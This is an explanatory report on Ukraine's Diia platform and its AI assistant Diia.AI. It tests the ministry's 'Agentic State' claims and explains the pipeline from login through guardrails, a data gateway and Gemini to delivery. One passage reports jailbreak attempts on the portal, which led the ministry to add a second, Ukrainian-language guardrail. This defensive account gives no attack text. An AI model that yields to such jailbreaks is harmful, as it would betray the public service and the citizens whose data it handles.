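# Ukraine's case for Diia.AI as a model for AI-powered government services

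## What are Diia and Diia.AI?

Diia, named after the Ukrainian word for "action", is the Ukrainian government's platform for digital documents and public services. It consists of a mobile app and a web portal. Diia.AI is the platform's AI assistant. Users type a request in everyday language, and the assistant advises them on which service to use. For a few services, it instead provides the finished result, such as a certificate to download from the chat. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation runs both Diia and Diia.AI. The ministry opened the assistant on the portal in September 2025 and in the app on 14 May 2026. Also in May 2026, Valeriia Koval, a deputy minister at the ministry, called the country's AI-powered services a "ready-made blueprint for the world" in an op-ed for the Kyiv Independent, an English-language newspaper.

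### The platform

Much of what another government would have to copy existed before the Diia.AI assistant. Oleksandr Bornyakov (also spelled Borniakov), who managed the move of government services to the Diia app from 2019 as deputy minister, described the app's growth in the BBC's *Why Ukraine is one of the world's most digital countries*. Driving licences came first. Covid certificates then brought in, by his estimate, another two or three million people. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the ministry added around 15 war-related services, including compensation claims for damaged or destroyed property. He put the cost of developing Diia at $5 million to $10 million, and said that developers in the UK would have cost five or ten times as much.

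The app and the portal overlap, but people use them differently. The app is partly a wallet. In 2025 it held 30 kinds of document, from driving licences to car insurance, and offered 40 services, such as paying tax, registering a car or applying to marry. The portal opens in a browser and offers 130 services for citizens and businesses. InternetUA's *Від військових сервісів до ШІ* (2026) reported in August that, by the ministry's own count, Ukraine has digitised fewer than half of its government services. An assistant can still give advice about the others, but it can't complete them in a chat because there is no digital service for it to use.

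Diia shows users data from state registers, the official databases that separate agencies keep on residents, property, taxpayers and so on. David Eaves, who studies digital government at University College London, told the BBC that the key to Ukraine's success was work done before the app. The country first set up a data exchange between government departments, using software similar to Estonia's, and then built the app on top of it. People applying for a benefit therefore do not have to retype their address, place of birth or marital status. With their permission, the system gets this data from the agencies that already hold it, and officials can check the stated income against tax records.

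Oksana Ferchuk, the current minister, also presents this arrangement as a matter of security. In her November 2026 column, *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни* (Ферчук, 2026), she wrote that Ukraine has no single database holding everything about everyone, and that the Trembita data exchange system protects the information.

The registers hold personal data, so users have to log in before any of it appears. Ukrainians usually log in to Diia with an electronic signature or through BankID, a system in which a person's bank confirms their identity. Diia.AI requires the same login. According to the ministry's launch message, which the news agency UNN carried in *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*, users click on the assistant, authorise on the portal, and then type a request. *Ukraine Sets a Global First with AI-Driven Public Services*, the launch notice on the government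 website Digital State UA, says the assistant "does not require passport details, banking, or personal data". The login probably explains this odd claim, since the registers can supply the user's details once their identity is confirmed.

### Chatbot, assistant, agent

The boundaries between chatbots, AI assistants and AI agents aren't settled. In ordinary use, a chatbot answers questions. An AI assistant helps with a task, such as finding the right form, explaining it or looking something up. An AI agent uses other software to change something during the conversation, such as by issuing a document from a register or making a payment.

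The ministry uses "assistant" and "agent" for the same product, sometimes in the same announcement. Its September 2025 launch message said the "AI agent" would "describe step-by-step what to do", which is advice. The label is therefore a poor guide to what Diia.AI does with any given request. It is more useful to ask whether the user leaves the chat with the service completed or with instructions for completing it. The ministry bases its claim to a world first on the same distinction, saying that Diia.AI delivers services while other countries' assistants only give advice.

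Two of its examples show the gap. If a user writes that shelling has damaged their house, Diia.AI recommends eRestoration, the state's programme for damaged housing, and explains how to apply, but the user still has to submit the application. A user who writes "give me an income certificate" receives the certificate, an official statement of earnings.

Many requests end somewhere in between. A user can ask about their property or their sole proprietorship (a registered one-person business), and the assistant retrieves the details from the registers. A chatbot limited to public web pages could not do that, but no agency has issued or decided anything. Koval gave another example in *Дія стає ближчою* (2026), a column for the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. When someone asks for a criminal-record extract, the system opens the page for ordering it. This saves the user from searching through menus,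 but they still have to order the extract, so it would be generous to count this as delivery.

### Launches and services

| Date | What opened, or is due to open | Head of the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Portal assistant, in open beta, with one deliverable service: the income certificate | Mykhailo Fedorov, minister |
| 14 May 2026 | App agent, in open beta, with three: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and traffic fines | Oleksandr Bornyakov, acting minister |
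| 15 July 2026 | Voice on the portal | Oleksandr Bornyakov, acting minister |
| End of 2026 (target) | Voice in the app, and a first proactive service | Oksana Ferchuk, minister |

Fedorov presented the portal assistant to President Volodymyr Zelensky on the day it opened. A notice from the President of Ukraine, *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025), quotes him as saying that the income certificate would be available "starting today" and that other services would follow gradually. In its launch message, the ministry promised a longer list of services by the end of the year. The assistant was in open beta, so anyone could use it while the ministry was still testing it, and users could like or dislike each answer.

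The app agent arrived eight months later. In *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation named Google's Gemini as the language model behind it and again described the product as an open beta that was "still learning". In *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application*, the journalist Veronika Dovhaniuk explained how the three services work. Users ask for a residence certificate, which shows their registered address, and download it from the chat. Parents can select one child or all of them. For traffic fines, the agent posts the amount, date and details of the violation without being asked. The user pays, and a receipt appears in the same chat.

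The fine counts as a delivered service by the test above, because the user has paid it by the end. But the AI seems to contribute little. The ministry describes a notification followed by a payment link, which ordinary software has been able to send for years. The residence certificates better illustrate what an agent adds, because a user can get an official document by asking for it in everyday language.

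On the portal, progress has been slower than Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation first suggested. In *Just say your request* (2026), the ministry wrote that the portal's new voice assistant, which uses speech technology from the company ElevenLabs, could do everything the text chat could. A user presses a button and speaks, and the assistant answers aloud and in text. The ministry's examples were hearing about the portal's services, finding information on one's sole proprietorship, checking one's insurance record and ordering an income certificate. Only the last of these produces a document, and it was already available in September 2025.

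The app's list has grown a little since May, although accounts conflict. In her column, published the day the portal gained voice, Koval wrote that people could already ask the app by voice to check for traffic fines, bring up a child's birth certificate, share a car's registration document or donate to the armed forces. But EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) cites an October ministry update in which voice in the app was still a target for the end of the year. The October update is the later account and is probably right. The actions may well work by text. They are modest, and apart from the donation, they mostly retrieve or share something that Diia already holds.

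A larger change would be the first proactive service, which the state would offer on its own initiative using data it already has. InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026), published in August, summarises an interview in which Ferchuk described the plan. If the registers show that someone is a student or belongs to a group entitled to benefits, the app would suggest the programmes and payments open to that person. The team was still deciding how to present the suggestions without irritating people. The ministry had already called the app agent "proactive" in May, when only the traffic-fine notice supported that description. Matching people to benefits they have never asked about is harder than notifying them of a fine, and a mistake could cost someone money.

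This winter, the ministry also plans to let users of Diia itself pay off tax debts and transfer money from foreign cards to Ukrainian banks, and to let foreigners log in, according to 24 Канал's *В приложении "Дия" зимой запустят три новых услуги для украинцев и иностранцев* (2026), published on 1 December. Adding a service to Diia does not automatically enable Diia.AI to complete it in the chat.

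### The officials

Diia.AI has had three political heads in little more than a year. Fedorov led the ministry when the portal assistant opened, and Ukrainians had long associated it with him personally. Muravskyi (2026) reported in *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation* that Fedorov left on 13 January 2026 to become defence minister, and that the government put Bornyakov in temporary charge. Bornyakov was still acting minister when the app agent came out in May, but he never got the permanent post. *Кінець епохи Мінцифри*, an analysis on the Ukrainian business news site Економічна правда, attributes this partly to a campaign of criticism that made it hard to find the votes in parliament.

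Parliament appointed Ferchuk to head the Digital Transformation Ministry on 16 July 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Rada appoints Deputy Defence Minister Ferchuk to head Digital Transformation Ministry* (2026). She had been a deputy defence minister responsible for digital work, after a career in telecoms, logistics and electronic document services. Fedorov lost the defence ministry in the same upheaval, and Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Cabinet Crisis Live*, called his dismissal a surprise. The change matters for Diia because, in Економічна правда's view, the digital ministry's influence over the rest of the government had depended largely on Fedorov's political weight and his direct line to the president. In August, Ferchuk was keeping the deputies and strategy she had inherited, as her interviewers noted in Економічна правда's *Знала Арахамію ще до війни*.

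The technical lead has also changed. In February 2026 the ministry's chief AI officer was Danylo Tsvok, who demonstrated early versions of its voice services at an ElevenLabs event in London (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Ukrainians will be able to communicate with the government by voice*, 2026). His successor is Roman Kyslyi, a lecturer and researcher at Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, whose full title is Chief AI Officer at the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, the ministry's AI unit (Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, 2026). According to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has appointed Chief AI Officer*, his job includes turning Diia.AI into a single window for dealing with the state. It also includes building what the ministry calls the Agentic State, in which AI agents run whole government processes instead of individual services and, in part, act before citizens ask.

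Koval has worked at the ministry since it was created and became a deputy minister in July 2025. dev.ua's *The government has appointed 5 new deputies to Fedorov* gives her title as Deputy Minister for the Development of the Ecosystem of Digital and Offline Personalized Services, which in practice means digital and administrative services. The Ukrainian AI services she recommended to the world in May 2026 were part of her own portfolio.

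## What does Valeriia Koval argue?

In her op-ed, *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, Koval argues that the war forced Ukraine's government to act fast, and that this produced a new model of government, which she calls the Agentic State. She says the model already works at the scale of a whole country and is therefore a blueprint for every other country.

Koval arranges her evidence under three "pillars". Most of her argument concerns the first, public services, where she cites Diia's reach, a list of world firsts and Diia.AI. The second is human capital, by which she means AI tools that help teachers and entrepreneurs. The third is adaptive regulation, in which the government prepares companies for future rules before passing binding laws.

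### From war to blueprint

There is good evidence that war made the ministry faster. Koval described the first days of the full-scale invasion to the Greek edition of WIRED (Velidakis, *Από το ψηφιακό κράτος στο «Agentic State»*, 2026). Many people had fled without their papers and then faced constant identity checks. The government had closed the state registers to protect the data, so the digital passports in Diia were unavailable. Within days the ministry added eDocument, a temporary proof of identity with the holder's passport details and tax number.

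But digital passports, which the op-ed lists among Ukraine's world records, must have existed before the invasion, since the closure affected them. Koval also cites Diia.City, the special legal and tax regime for technology companies. Nataliia Denikeieva, the deputy minister responsible for it, told parliament's digital transformation committee on 20 August 2026 that it opened two weeks before the invasion. The war seems to have sped up a programme that was already well under way.

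To show scale, Koval cites 24 million users of the app and 7 million of the portal, which she equates with more than 70% of citizens over 14. Those figures are for Diia as a whole. When she wrote, about one million people had tried the app agent. Ferchuk told the committee that Diia offered more than 70 services in the app and more than 200 on the portal, but Diia.AI can complete only a handful of them.

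The last step fits awkwardly with the first. If Ukraine moved so quickly because of the war, a government at peace would need another reason to hurry, and Koval doesn't suggest one. She also concludes that Ukraine is showing what "next-generation democracy" looks like, but her examples are all about administration and business. Ferchuk has ruled out elections through Diia for now, according to the Ukrainian news site Kurs in *"Diia" will start recommending available payments, benefits and programs to Ukrainians* (2026). The ministry does want to use the platform more for surveys and collecting ideas about services.

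### Which of the evidence concerns AI?

Koval presents her article as a lesson in AI-powered services, but half of her main examples don't involve AI.

| Example in the op-ed | Does it use AI? | Result that Koval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Digital passports | No | First country to give them the same legal standing as physical ones |
| Business registration | No | Two seconds |
| Marriage by video call | No | A world first and a "lifeline" for soldiers at the front |
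| Diia.City | No | More than 4,300 resident companies |
| Package of options for new parents | Unclear; she writes "algorithms" | None |
| Diia.AI | Yes | 100,000 users in a day, over one million in a week |
| Test generation in Mriia | Yes | "Thousands of hours" saved; a pilot in 150 schools |
| Advice tools on Diia.Business | Yes | None |

The best-documented achievements don't involve AI. *About Diia*, an older ministry page, says business registration takes ten minutes and already calls it the fastest in the world. Cutting that to two seconds is a real improvement, but it requires good registers and automatic checks, with no obvious role for a language model.

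Koval told WIRED Greece that more than 75,000 couples had married online through Diia by September 2026. Just over 2,000 of these, roughly 3%, were military families. The service may well be the lifeline she describes for a soldier who cannot leave the front, but most of its users are civilians who find it convenient.

Diia.City had grown to more than 4,550 companies by August, and Denikeieva told the committee that they had paid 32.7 billion hryvnias in tax in the first seven months of the year. She warned against comparing years, because the number and size of the member companies keep changing. The government has also widened the list of eligible activities several times, for instance to include drone makers. Denikeieva estimated that about 90% of Ukraine's conventional IT companies had already joined and said the project had nearly reached a plateau. Some members of parliament and officials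 in other ministries call it a Ukrainian tax haven, but she rejects that description. Because Diia.City is a tax regime for technology companies, its results provide little evidence about whether an AI assistant can deliver government services.

The evidence for the third pillar has a similar gap. Koval cites a White Paper on AI regulation, a regulatory sandbox in which companies test products under expert supervision, and a self-regulatory organisation whose members include Grammarly and Preply. These are all aimed at private companies, and none shows how the ministry checks its own assistant.

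### Mriia and Diia.Business

Apart from Diia.AI, two of Koval's examples clearly use AI. One is Mriia, a school platform that the digital ministry runs with the Ministry of Education and Science. Koval writes that its neural networks help teachers generate tests, "saving thousands of hours of routine work", and that 150 schools are piloting this successfully. She does not say how the hours were measured or over what period. Even 5,000 hours would be only about 33 per school.

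Ferchuk gave the committee a fuller account in August. A teacher uploads one test, and the AI generates a different version for each pupil so that they cannot copy answers. A second tool drafts school timetables that account for teachers' availability and the mix of hard and easy subjects in a day. According to Ferchuk, school administrators usually say this takes them more than a week, while the AI proposes a timetable within two hours. This figure is more useful than the one in the op-ed because it compares the same task before and after AI. It still relies on administrators' memory and leaves out the time they spend correcting the draft.

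About 4,500 schools had joined Mriia by then, which Ferchuk said was 35% to 40% of the schools the ministry wants to reach. That figure covers the whole platform, and she did not say how many schools were using the AI tools. She said some schools had complained that higher authorities still demand paper records, and that the ministry was checking whether this was true. If it is, some teachers are keeping both paper and digital records, and the software may be adding to their work.

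Officials also gave the committee different accounts of what the AI does with pupils' results. Ferchuk said that it helps produce a "learning path" showing where a pupil or class has fallen behind. Koval then said that the AI did not currently analyse children or their learning, and that it worked from textbooks and other teaching materials. Kira Rudyk, a member of parliament, pointed out the conflict. After several questions, Koval explained that any data sent for analysis had no names attached, and that the ministry's own system matched the results to pupils afterwards. The two accounts are compatible if the AI receives marks without pupils' names.

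Koval says that "intelligent algorithms" on Diia.Business, the state's portal for entrepreneurs, help people find grants, write business plans and analyse export markets. She compares these tools to free consulting agencies. The op-ed gives no figures on how many people use them or whether users win more grants or export more as a result.

### Where the "Agentic State" comes from

The ministry probably took the term from *The Agentic State*, a white paper that appeared a year before the op-ed. In it, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) described a government in which AI systems "perceive, reason, and act with minimal human intervention", and compared the coming change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century. The first version, from May 2025, covered ten areas of government, from services and procurement to crisis response and rulemaking.

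The paper had close links to Ukraine. The Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, which has a sister centre in Kyiv, published it. The lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia. When an expanded version came out at the Tallinn Digital Summit in October 2025, he was advising Ukraine's first deputy prime minister on AI and digital transformation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*. Fedorov held that post at the time. The paper is therefore better read as part of the thinking behind Ukraine's policy than as an outsider's endorsement.

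Ilves and colleagues' discussion of "life events" helps in judging Koval's claims. Life events are bundles of the services that people need at moments such as the birth of a child. These bundles work for standard cases, but one designed in advance won't fit the paper's example of a single mother who is not a citizen, gives birth away from her home jurisdiction, and has nowhere secure to live. An AI agent could in principle put together the right services for her on the spot. Designing the bundles is also expensive. In Estonia, reworking the services for major life events cost millions of euros.

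They also distinguish between two kinds of proactive service. Most current services follow fixed rules or triggers, such as sending a reminder when a deadline is near. An agentic service would identify people who might benefit from something like a new training programme and contact them directly. Over time, it could learn which messages suit which people.

In one of the paper's examples, a person writes that a storm has damaged their house, and an agent files the insurance claim, applies for relief funds and schedules the inspections. Diia.AI is not yet this capable, and users still have to apply for housing compensation themselves.

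Ilves and colleagues are also more cautious than Koval about how much anyone knows. They write in the paper that there is "no playbook or catalogue of best practices" for agentic AI in government, and that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment. Koval offered a ready-made blueprint twelve months later, when Ukraine's app agent had been open for a few weeks at most.

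The first version also leaves out several subjects that another government would need to consider before adopting the idea, including AI safety and ethics, regulation, and dependence on foreign suppliers. Researchers have begun to address some of these. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, found that AI agents worsen existing weaknesses in public-sector oversight. Public bodies tend to rely on separate compliance units that approve a system at particular moments, whereas agents need continuous supervision. Ballesteros (2025), in *Learning as infrastructure*, was more concerned about delay, and drew on the white paper to argue that governments have suffered from acting late in every previous wave of technology. Both concerns could be justified, but Koval's op-ed addresses only delay.

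The ministry uses the term more loosely than the paper does. Fedorov had already said in May 2025 that the ministry had rethought Diia. He promised a test version of the portal assistant for June (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Diia will have an AI assistant for services*, 2025), but it arrived in September. He also wanted the app itself to become a full AI agent, dev.ua reported in *We have completely rethought what we are doing with Diia*. In *Ukraine Turns Public Services Into One Click*, he later called the goal an "agentive, proactive state".

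Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's chief AI officer, gave a more concrete definition in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). In an agentic state, he said, AI agents handle the whole interaction between citizens and agencies and can anticipate what people need. His definition covers service delivery, one of the paper's ten areas and a sensible place to start. But Koval calls Ukraine a pioneer of the Agentic State as a whole, and her op-ed mostly describes better access to services.

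### Is Diia proactive yet?

Koval's main example of proactivity is the birth of a child. She writes that algorithms "help assemble a package of available options for new parents", including social payments and other benefits. She uses the present tense, but other statements from the ministry make it doubtful that AI was doing anything like this in May 2026.

In October 2025 the ministry still described proactive services as a planned next step. Dmytro Ovcharenko, a technical director on the project, gave two examples in *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025): suggesting grants to someone registering as an entrepreneur, and international programmes to a new university student. In March 2026 Tsvok told RBC-Ukraine that someone could write "I've had a baby" and the agent would suggest the paperwork and offer to apply for a BabyBox, a support package for newborns. That would be useful,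 but it isn't proactive, because the parent has to write first.

Koval described a different process in June, shortly after the op-ed, when Dmytro Levytskyi of RBC-Ukraine asked her how the Agentic State would work in practice (*Міф про вибори в "Дії" та нові сервіси на літо*, 2026). She said the system detects that someone has registered a birth, and an AI agent then works out which social benefits are available. Without the parents having to ask, it might offer them eMaliatko, an existing Diia package that combines the paperwork for a newborn.

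In August, Ferchuk said the first proactive service, which would suggest benefits based on register data, was due by the end of the year. Kurs reported that the ministry would assess its effectiveness and users' reactions after the launch. If this was to be the first such service, either the one in Koval's op-ed was not running or her minister did not consider it proactive.

On the most charitable reading, Koval had eMaliatko in mind. It is older than Diia.AI and combines several services, so her sentence would be roughly accurate. But parents open eMaliatko themselves, whereas the planned service would start with a match in the registers and reach people who may not know they are entitled to anything. eMaliatko is also the kind of prepared bundle that Ilves and colleagues want agents to replace.

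Another difficulty is that when the op-ed appeared in May, Diia could at best have told uninsured mothers about the maternity payment and sent them to an office. Koval told the committee in August that since the start of the year these women had been able to apply only offline, through the Pension Fund, and that this had been a big problem. An online version was then about to enter beta testing.

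The app agent's traffic-fine notices are proactive, but they depend on what the white paper means by a fixed trigger, because the app sends a message when a fine appears in a register. The ministry has planned something similar for taxes on land, property and luxury cars. Ukrainians owe about 5 billion hryvnias in these taxes, by its preliminary estimate, and many may not know it. Koval told the committee that people would be able to see and pay the debts in Diia from early September, and that the app would later notify them of each new charge, with 60 days to pay. In December, paying off tax debts was still on the list of services for the winter.

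Notices like these could do more for people than a conversation with a chatbot, but a proactive state depends heavily on its records. Koval mentioned people who receive tax bills for property they sold long ago, and she hopes that showing them the charges will help the ministry clean up what she called "dirty data". People have a reason to complain about a wrong bill, but those the system wrongly leaves off a benefits list would probably never find out.

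As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have launched the service that Ferchuk promised, although it could have begun a small test without much publicity. Its own deadline is the end of the month.

### What the op-ed leaves out

In her short newspaper article, Koval measures Diia.AI by how many people tried it. She gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell how often the assistant misunderstood a request or gave wrong advice. She also doesn't say what it cost to build or run. These omissions affect her argument because another government would need to know both the error rate and the cost to decide whether to follow Ukraine.

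Koval also leaves out Google. She writes that Ukraine's experience demonstrates that innovation "doesn't require a Silicon Valley", but Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini model. The AI in Mriia uses Google too, as Koval told the committee three months later. The planned national language model, which the ministry is developing with the mobile operator Kyivstar, starts from Google's open model Gemma 3, according to Kurs. Ukraine has certainly shown that a country can build useful services without a technology industry on the scale of Silicon Valley's, but not that it can do so without using technology from such an industry.

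The ministry is trying to reduce this dependence. Ferchuk said in August that equipment for a state "AI factory" had arrived and that staff were testing which models ran better in the cloud and which on the government's own hardware. The ministry expects to open the national model for public testing in January 2027.

The op-ed doesn't mention international donors, although an early press kit for the Diia app credited them, businesses and several state bodies with helping to create it. A poorer country that wanted to copy Diia would have to find similar backers or pay for everything itself.

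Finally, Koval repeats the claim that Diia.AI is the world's first national AI assistant to deliver services, but doesn't mention any other government's assistant. The ministry used to be more willing to make comparisons. The press kit makes the more modest but checkable claim that Ukraine was the fourth country in Europe and the tenth in the world to put driving licences on smartphones.

### Koval's later statements

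Koval's later descriptions of Diia.AI are more cautious than the op-ed, though she has not withdrawn anything in it. In June Levytskyi asked her when the portal assistant would issue documents other than the income certificate. She answered that the next big improvement would be voice. She said the number of services in the app would grow gradually and the priority for now was to collect feedback and improve the system.

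In her July column for 24 Канал, Koval left out the geopolitics and argued that voice would improve access. She wrote that speaking to Diia.AI should help older people, people with impaired sight and anyone who cannot type at that moment. She compared it to talking to a consultant at one of Ukraine's administrative service centres. This argument is more modest than the one in the op-ed and, if the voice feature works well, stronger. A person who struggles with menus may benefit a great deal from an assistant that only finds the right page and explains the terms on it.

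In August, Koval told the committee that the portal assistant and the app agent were still separate chats. The ministry wanted to combine them so that the AI would understand what a user had asked for on either platform, which she called a major architectural task. This is a normal problem for a young product, but it makes Diia.AI less finished than "ready-made" implies.

By September, Koval was talking about the Agentic State largely in the future tense. She told WIRED Greece that people "will no longer need" to understand how the state works in order to get a service. The interviewer, summarising her account, wrote that today's users still search for services themselves, read the conditions, fill in forms and go through many steps. In the op-ed, she had written that Ukrainians using Diia "bypass that barrier entirely".

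Some of her colleagues still make the bolder claim. Also in September, chief AI officer Roman Kyslyi wrote in *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* (2026), a column for 24 Канал, that moving services online was no longer Ukraine's main task. By its own count a month earlier, the ministry had digitised fewer than half of them. Diia.AI had gained one new function by then, which let users manage their credit history.

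### Support from outside

Some people outside Ukraine's government also think other countries can learn from it. One is Andrew D'Anieri, associate director of the Eurasia Center at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In *The West can learn from Ukraine's AI future vision beyond the battlefield*, D'Anieri (2026) wrote in June that Ukraine could be a model for advanced economies that want to use AI in public services. He attributes this to quick government decisions, skill in deploying AI and a population with a great need for services.

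His explanation of why Ukraine moved fast is more specific than Koval's. The country is short of people, and many of its most talented workers have gone into defence, so the state has to automate to keep services running. This makes the lesson easier to apply elsewhere, because many peaceful countries also have too few officials for their work. He also thinks reliable digital services could help Ukrainians who lost their homes, and might persuade some professionals who left after 2022 to return.

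D'Anieri accepts that the ministry might not have moved so fast on Diia.AI without the war, and he doubts that many Western governments will be as willing to let AI handle their dealings with citizens. He expects concerns about privacy and security to grow as Ukraine releases more products. Like Koval, he gives no figures on accuracy or cost, so his article adds a second opinion more than new evidence.

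Koval recommends starting with something much smaller than an Agentic State. A Western government could build an agent for one narrow task, such as filing an individual tax document, with safeguards for data and safety. It could then improve the agent before doing anything larger, much as armies test a few drones before ordering in bulk. Ukraine began similarly, with a portal assistant that could issue one certificate.

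## How does Diia.AI carry out a request?

When a user types "I need an income certificate" into the portal assistant, Google's Gemini, a language model, identifies which service the user wants. Conventional software, much of it older than Diia.AI, then looks up the user's income in a state register, produces the certificate and delivers it.

The ministry built the assistant with Kitsoft, a private Ukrainian company that makes software for governments. The ministry connected and adjusted the model, and Kitsoft linked it to government services, according to the company's summary of an interview that its chief executive, Oleksandr Iefremov, gave to the news site LIGA.net.

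The table shows how a request moves through the portal. It combines accounts from the ministry, Kitsoft and the press, which agree on the main steps but differ on some details.

| Step | What happens | What Gemini receives |
|---|---|---|
| Login and consent | The user logs in to the portal and agrees to the interaction | Nothing |
| Guardrail filter | Software blocks harmful or suspicious messages | Nothing yet |
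| Gateway | Software takes out names, addresses, document numbers and other identifiers | Nothing yet |
| Interpretation | Gemini matches the request to a service | The request without identifiers, and descriptions of the available services |
| Service call | The Liquio platform starts the income certificate service | Probably a short message on whether the order went through |
| Register and document | Diia retrieves the income data and generates the certificate | Nothing |
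| Delivery | The certificate goes to the user's portal account, and Diia sends an email | Nothing |

### Login, guardrail and gateway

Digital State UA's article on the assistant's architecture, *Diia.AI*, says the process starts when the user logs in and gives consent. The login identifies whose certificate is being requested, so Gemini doesn't need a name or tax number.

Fedorov wrote in *Diia.AI*, an op-ed from the week of the launch, that every message goes through a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful or suspicious text. It is meant partly to stop jailbreaks, messages written to make a language model ignore its instructions. The portal received so many hostile messages that the ministry had to add another guardrail, Bornyakov said in dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. The team developed its protections for the Ukrainian language, according to a case study by Apolitical,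 a network for public servants. This is sensible because a filter built around English phrasing could miss the same attack in Ukrainian.

The other component is a barrier between the user and Gemini, meant to keep personal data on the government's side. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine calls it a gateway in *A global case study from Google* (2026). It is unclear from the accounts whether the guardrail or the gateway comes first.

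The request "I need an income certificate" contains nothing for the gateway to remove. If the user instead writes, "I'm Olena Shevchenko and my bank wants an income certificate," descriptions differ on what Gemini would receive.

According to Digital State UA and Kitsoft, the gateway deletes the identifiers and passes on only the essence of the request, which here might be "the user needs an income certificate for a bank". According to Apolitical, the gateway replaces the identifiers with neutral placeholders, so Gemini might receive "I'm PERSON_1 and my bank wants an income certificate." A secure government system restores the identifiers afterwards.

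Bornyakov described something closer to substitution, in which intermediary software encodes the personal data, the model replies, and the software decodes the reply before the user reads it. The ministry also mentioned "encrypted digital codes" in a statement in Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*. These codes are presumably labels such as "PERSON_1", because a language model can't interpret properly encrypted text but can treat a label as a name without receiving the real one.

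Deleting names and replacing them with placeholders give the same result for one person's income certificate, but the results could differ when a message mentions several people. If a parent requests a certificate for one child and mentions another, deleting both names would make it impossible for Gemini to tell the children apart, while placeholders would keep them distinct. The app avoids this problem by having the user select the person from a list.

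Substitution seems more likely, at least in the app, because Bornyakov's description is more specific and "removal" could be a loose term for the same thing. But he was speaking in May 2026, just after the app launch, and the descriptions of removal concern the portal, so the ministry may instead have changed its approach.

With either method, some personal information probably still reaches the model. The ministry advises people to write "I'm a veteran and want to start my own business" instead of asking a general question, so that the agent can find suitable grants. Gemini can use that fact only if the gateway lets it through. Veteran status alone doesn't identify anyone, but it is still personal information. The ministry also asks users never to type passport numbers, bank card numbers or medical diagnoses. This reasonable precaution suggests that the ministry doesn't expect the gateway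 to catch everything.

### What Gemini does with it

Gemini runs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for organisations that use its models in their own products. In Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025), Fedorov called the arrangement hybrid. The model runs in Google's cloud, while personal data stays on the government's own systems.

For the income certificate, Gemini's task is mainly to match the user's request to a service. Users don't need to know the document's official name, as they would with a menu, because a language model can recognise that "I need an income certificate" and "the bank wants proof of what I earned last year" are requests for the same document. It can also reply with a question if the request is unclear.

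Advice requires more from the model because it has to write the answer. Someone who asks how to sell a car through Diia needs a correct list of steps, and the rules may have changed since Google trained Gemini. Two common ways to supply this knowledge are fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected material, and retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged. In retrieval, the software searches current documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question.

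Officials and developers have described Diia.AI both as a fine-tuned model and as a retrieval-based system. Fedorov wrote that the ministry had "further fine-tuned" Gemini on material from Diia, Diia.Business and other services, and that the assistant answers from everything it learned in training. Kitsoft also mentions fine-tuning by the ministry. But in the summary of his talk *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, Dmytro Ovcharenko, the technical director who worked on the assistant, described a retrieval-based approach to fighting misinformation and said the team also had to deal with unpredictable hallucinations, or false statements by the model. Denys Korovin, the ministry's AI product manager, promised in the summary of his talk *AI as a Product* to explain "our RAG architecture", using the abbreviation for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual technical name for the method.

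The developers are more likely to be right about where the facts come from. Retrieval suits government services because staff can correct a document when a rule changes, without retraining the model. Thian's article *How low-code sets the foundation for the world's first government AI agent*, based on an interview with Iefremov, reports that Kitsoft has also built a tool for keeping such information in a structured knowledge base. The ministry may also have fine-tuned Gemini, perhaps to improve its tone or its choice of services. Or Fedorov may have been using "fine-tune" loosely, since he wrote that the team uses people's feedback to "fine-tune the assistant".

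Retrieval reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The search can find the wrong passage, or the model can misread the right one. Fedorov also warned that Diia.AI may give different answers to identical questions, because it generates each reply from scratch. Differences in wording alone are harmless, but it would be a problem if two people in the same circumstances received different advice about whether they could apply for a grant.

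It is unclear which version of Gemini Diia.AI now uses. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) named Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ministry wrote only "Gemini Flash" in March 2026 and just "Gemini" at the app launch in May. Google Cloud listed 1 June 2026 as the date after which customers could no longer use 2.0 Flash on its platform. Unless Google postponed that date or made an exception, Diia.AI now runs on a newer model.

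Google was also due to block new access to 2.0 Flash a month before retiring it. The app agent opened during that month, so the ministry had good reason to build it on a newer model from the start. One candidate is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in June 2025. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out five days after the app launch.

Older test results may not fully apply to the new model. A newer model may well handle Ukrainian better, but it can also respond differently to the same instructions. Google advises customers to test all critical features when they switch. The ministry would have to repeat any fine-tuning of 2.0 Flash on the replacement, but it could reuse a knowledge base.

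### From the request to the certificate

Once Gemini has recognised the request, it orders the certificate using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for describing outside tools to a language model. Kitsoft compares MCP to an API, a set of rules for sending requests from one program to another. According to Digital State UA, MCP in Diia describes the available services, the information each one needs and the result it returns.

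A description of the income certificate service might look like this. It is an invented illustration and does not show Diia's actual code.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Name | order_income_certificate |
| Purpose | Orders an official statement of the user's income |
| Inputs | First and last month of the period |
| Result | Order number and status: accepted, ready or failed |

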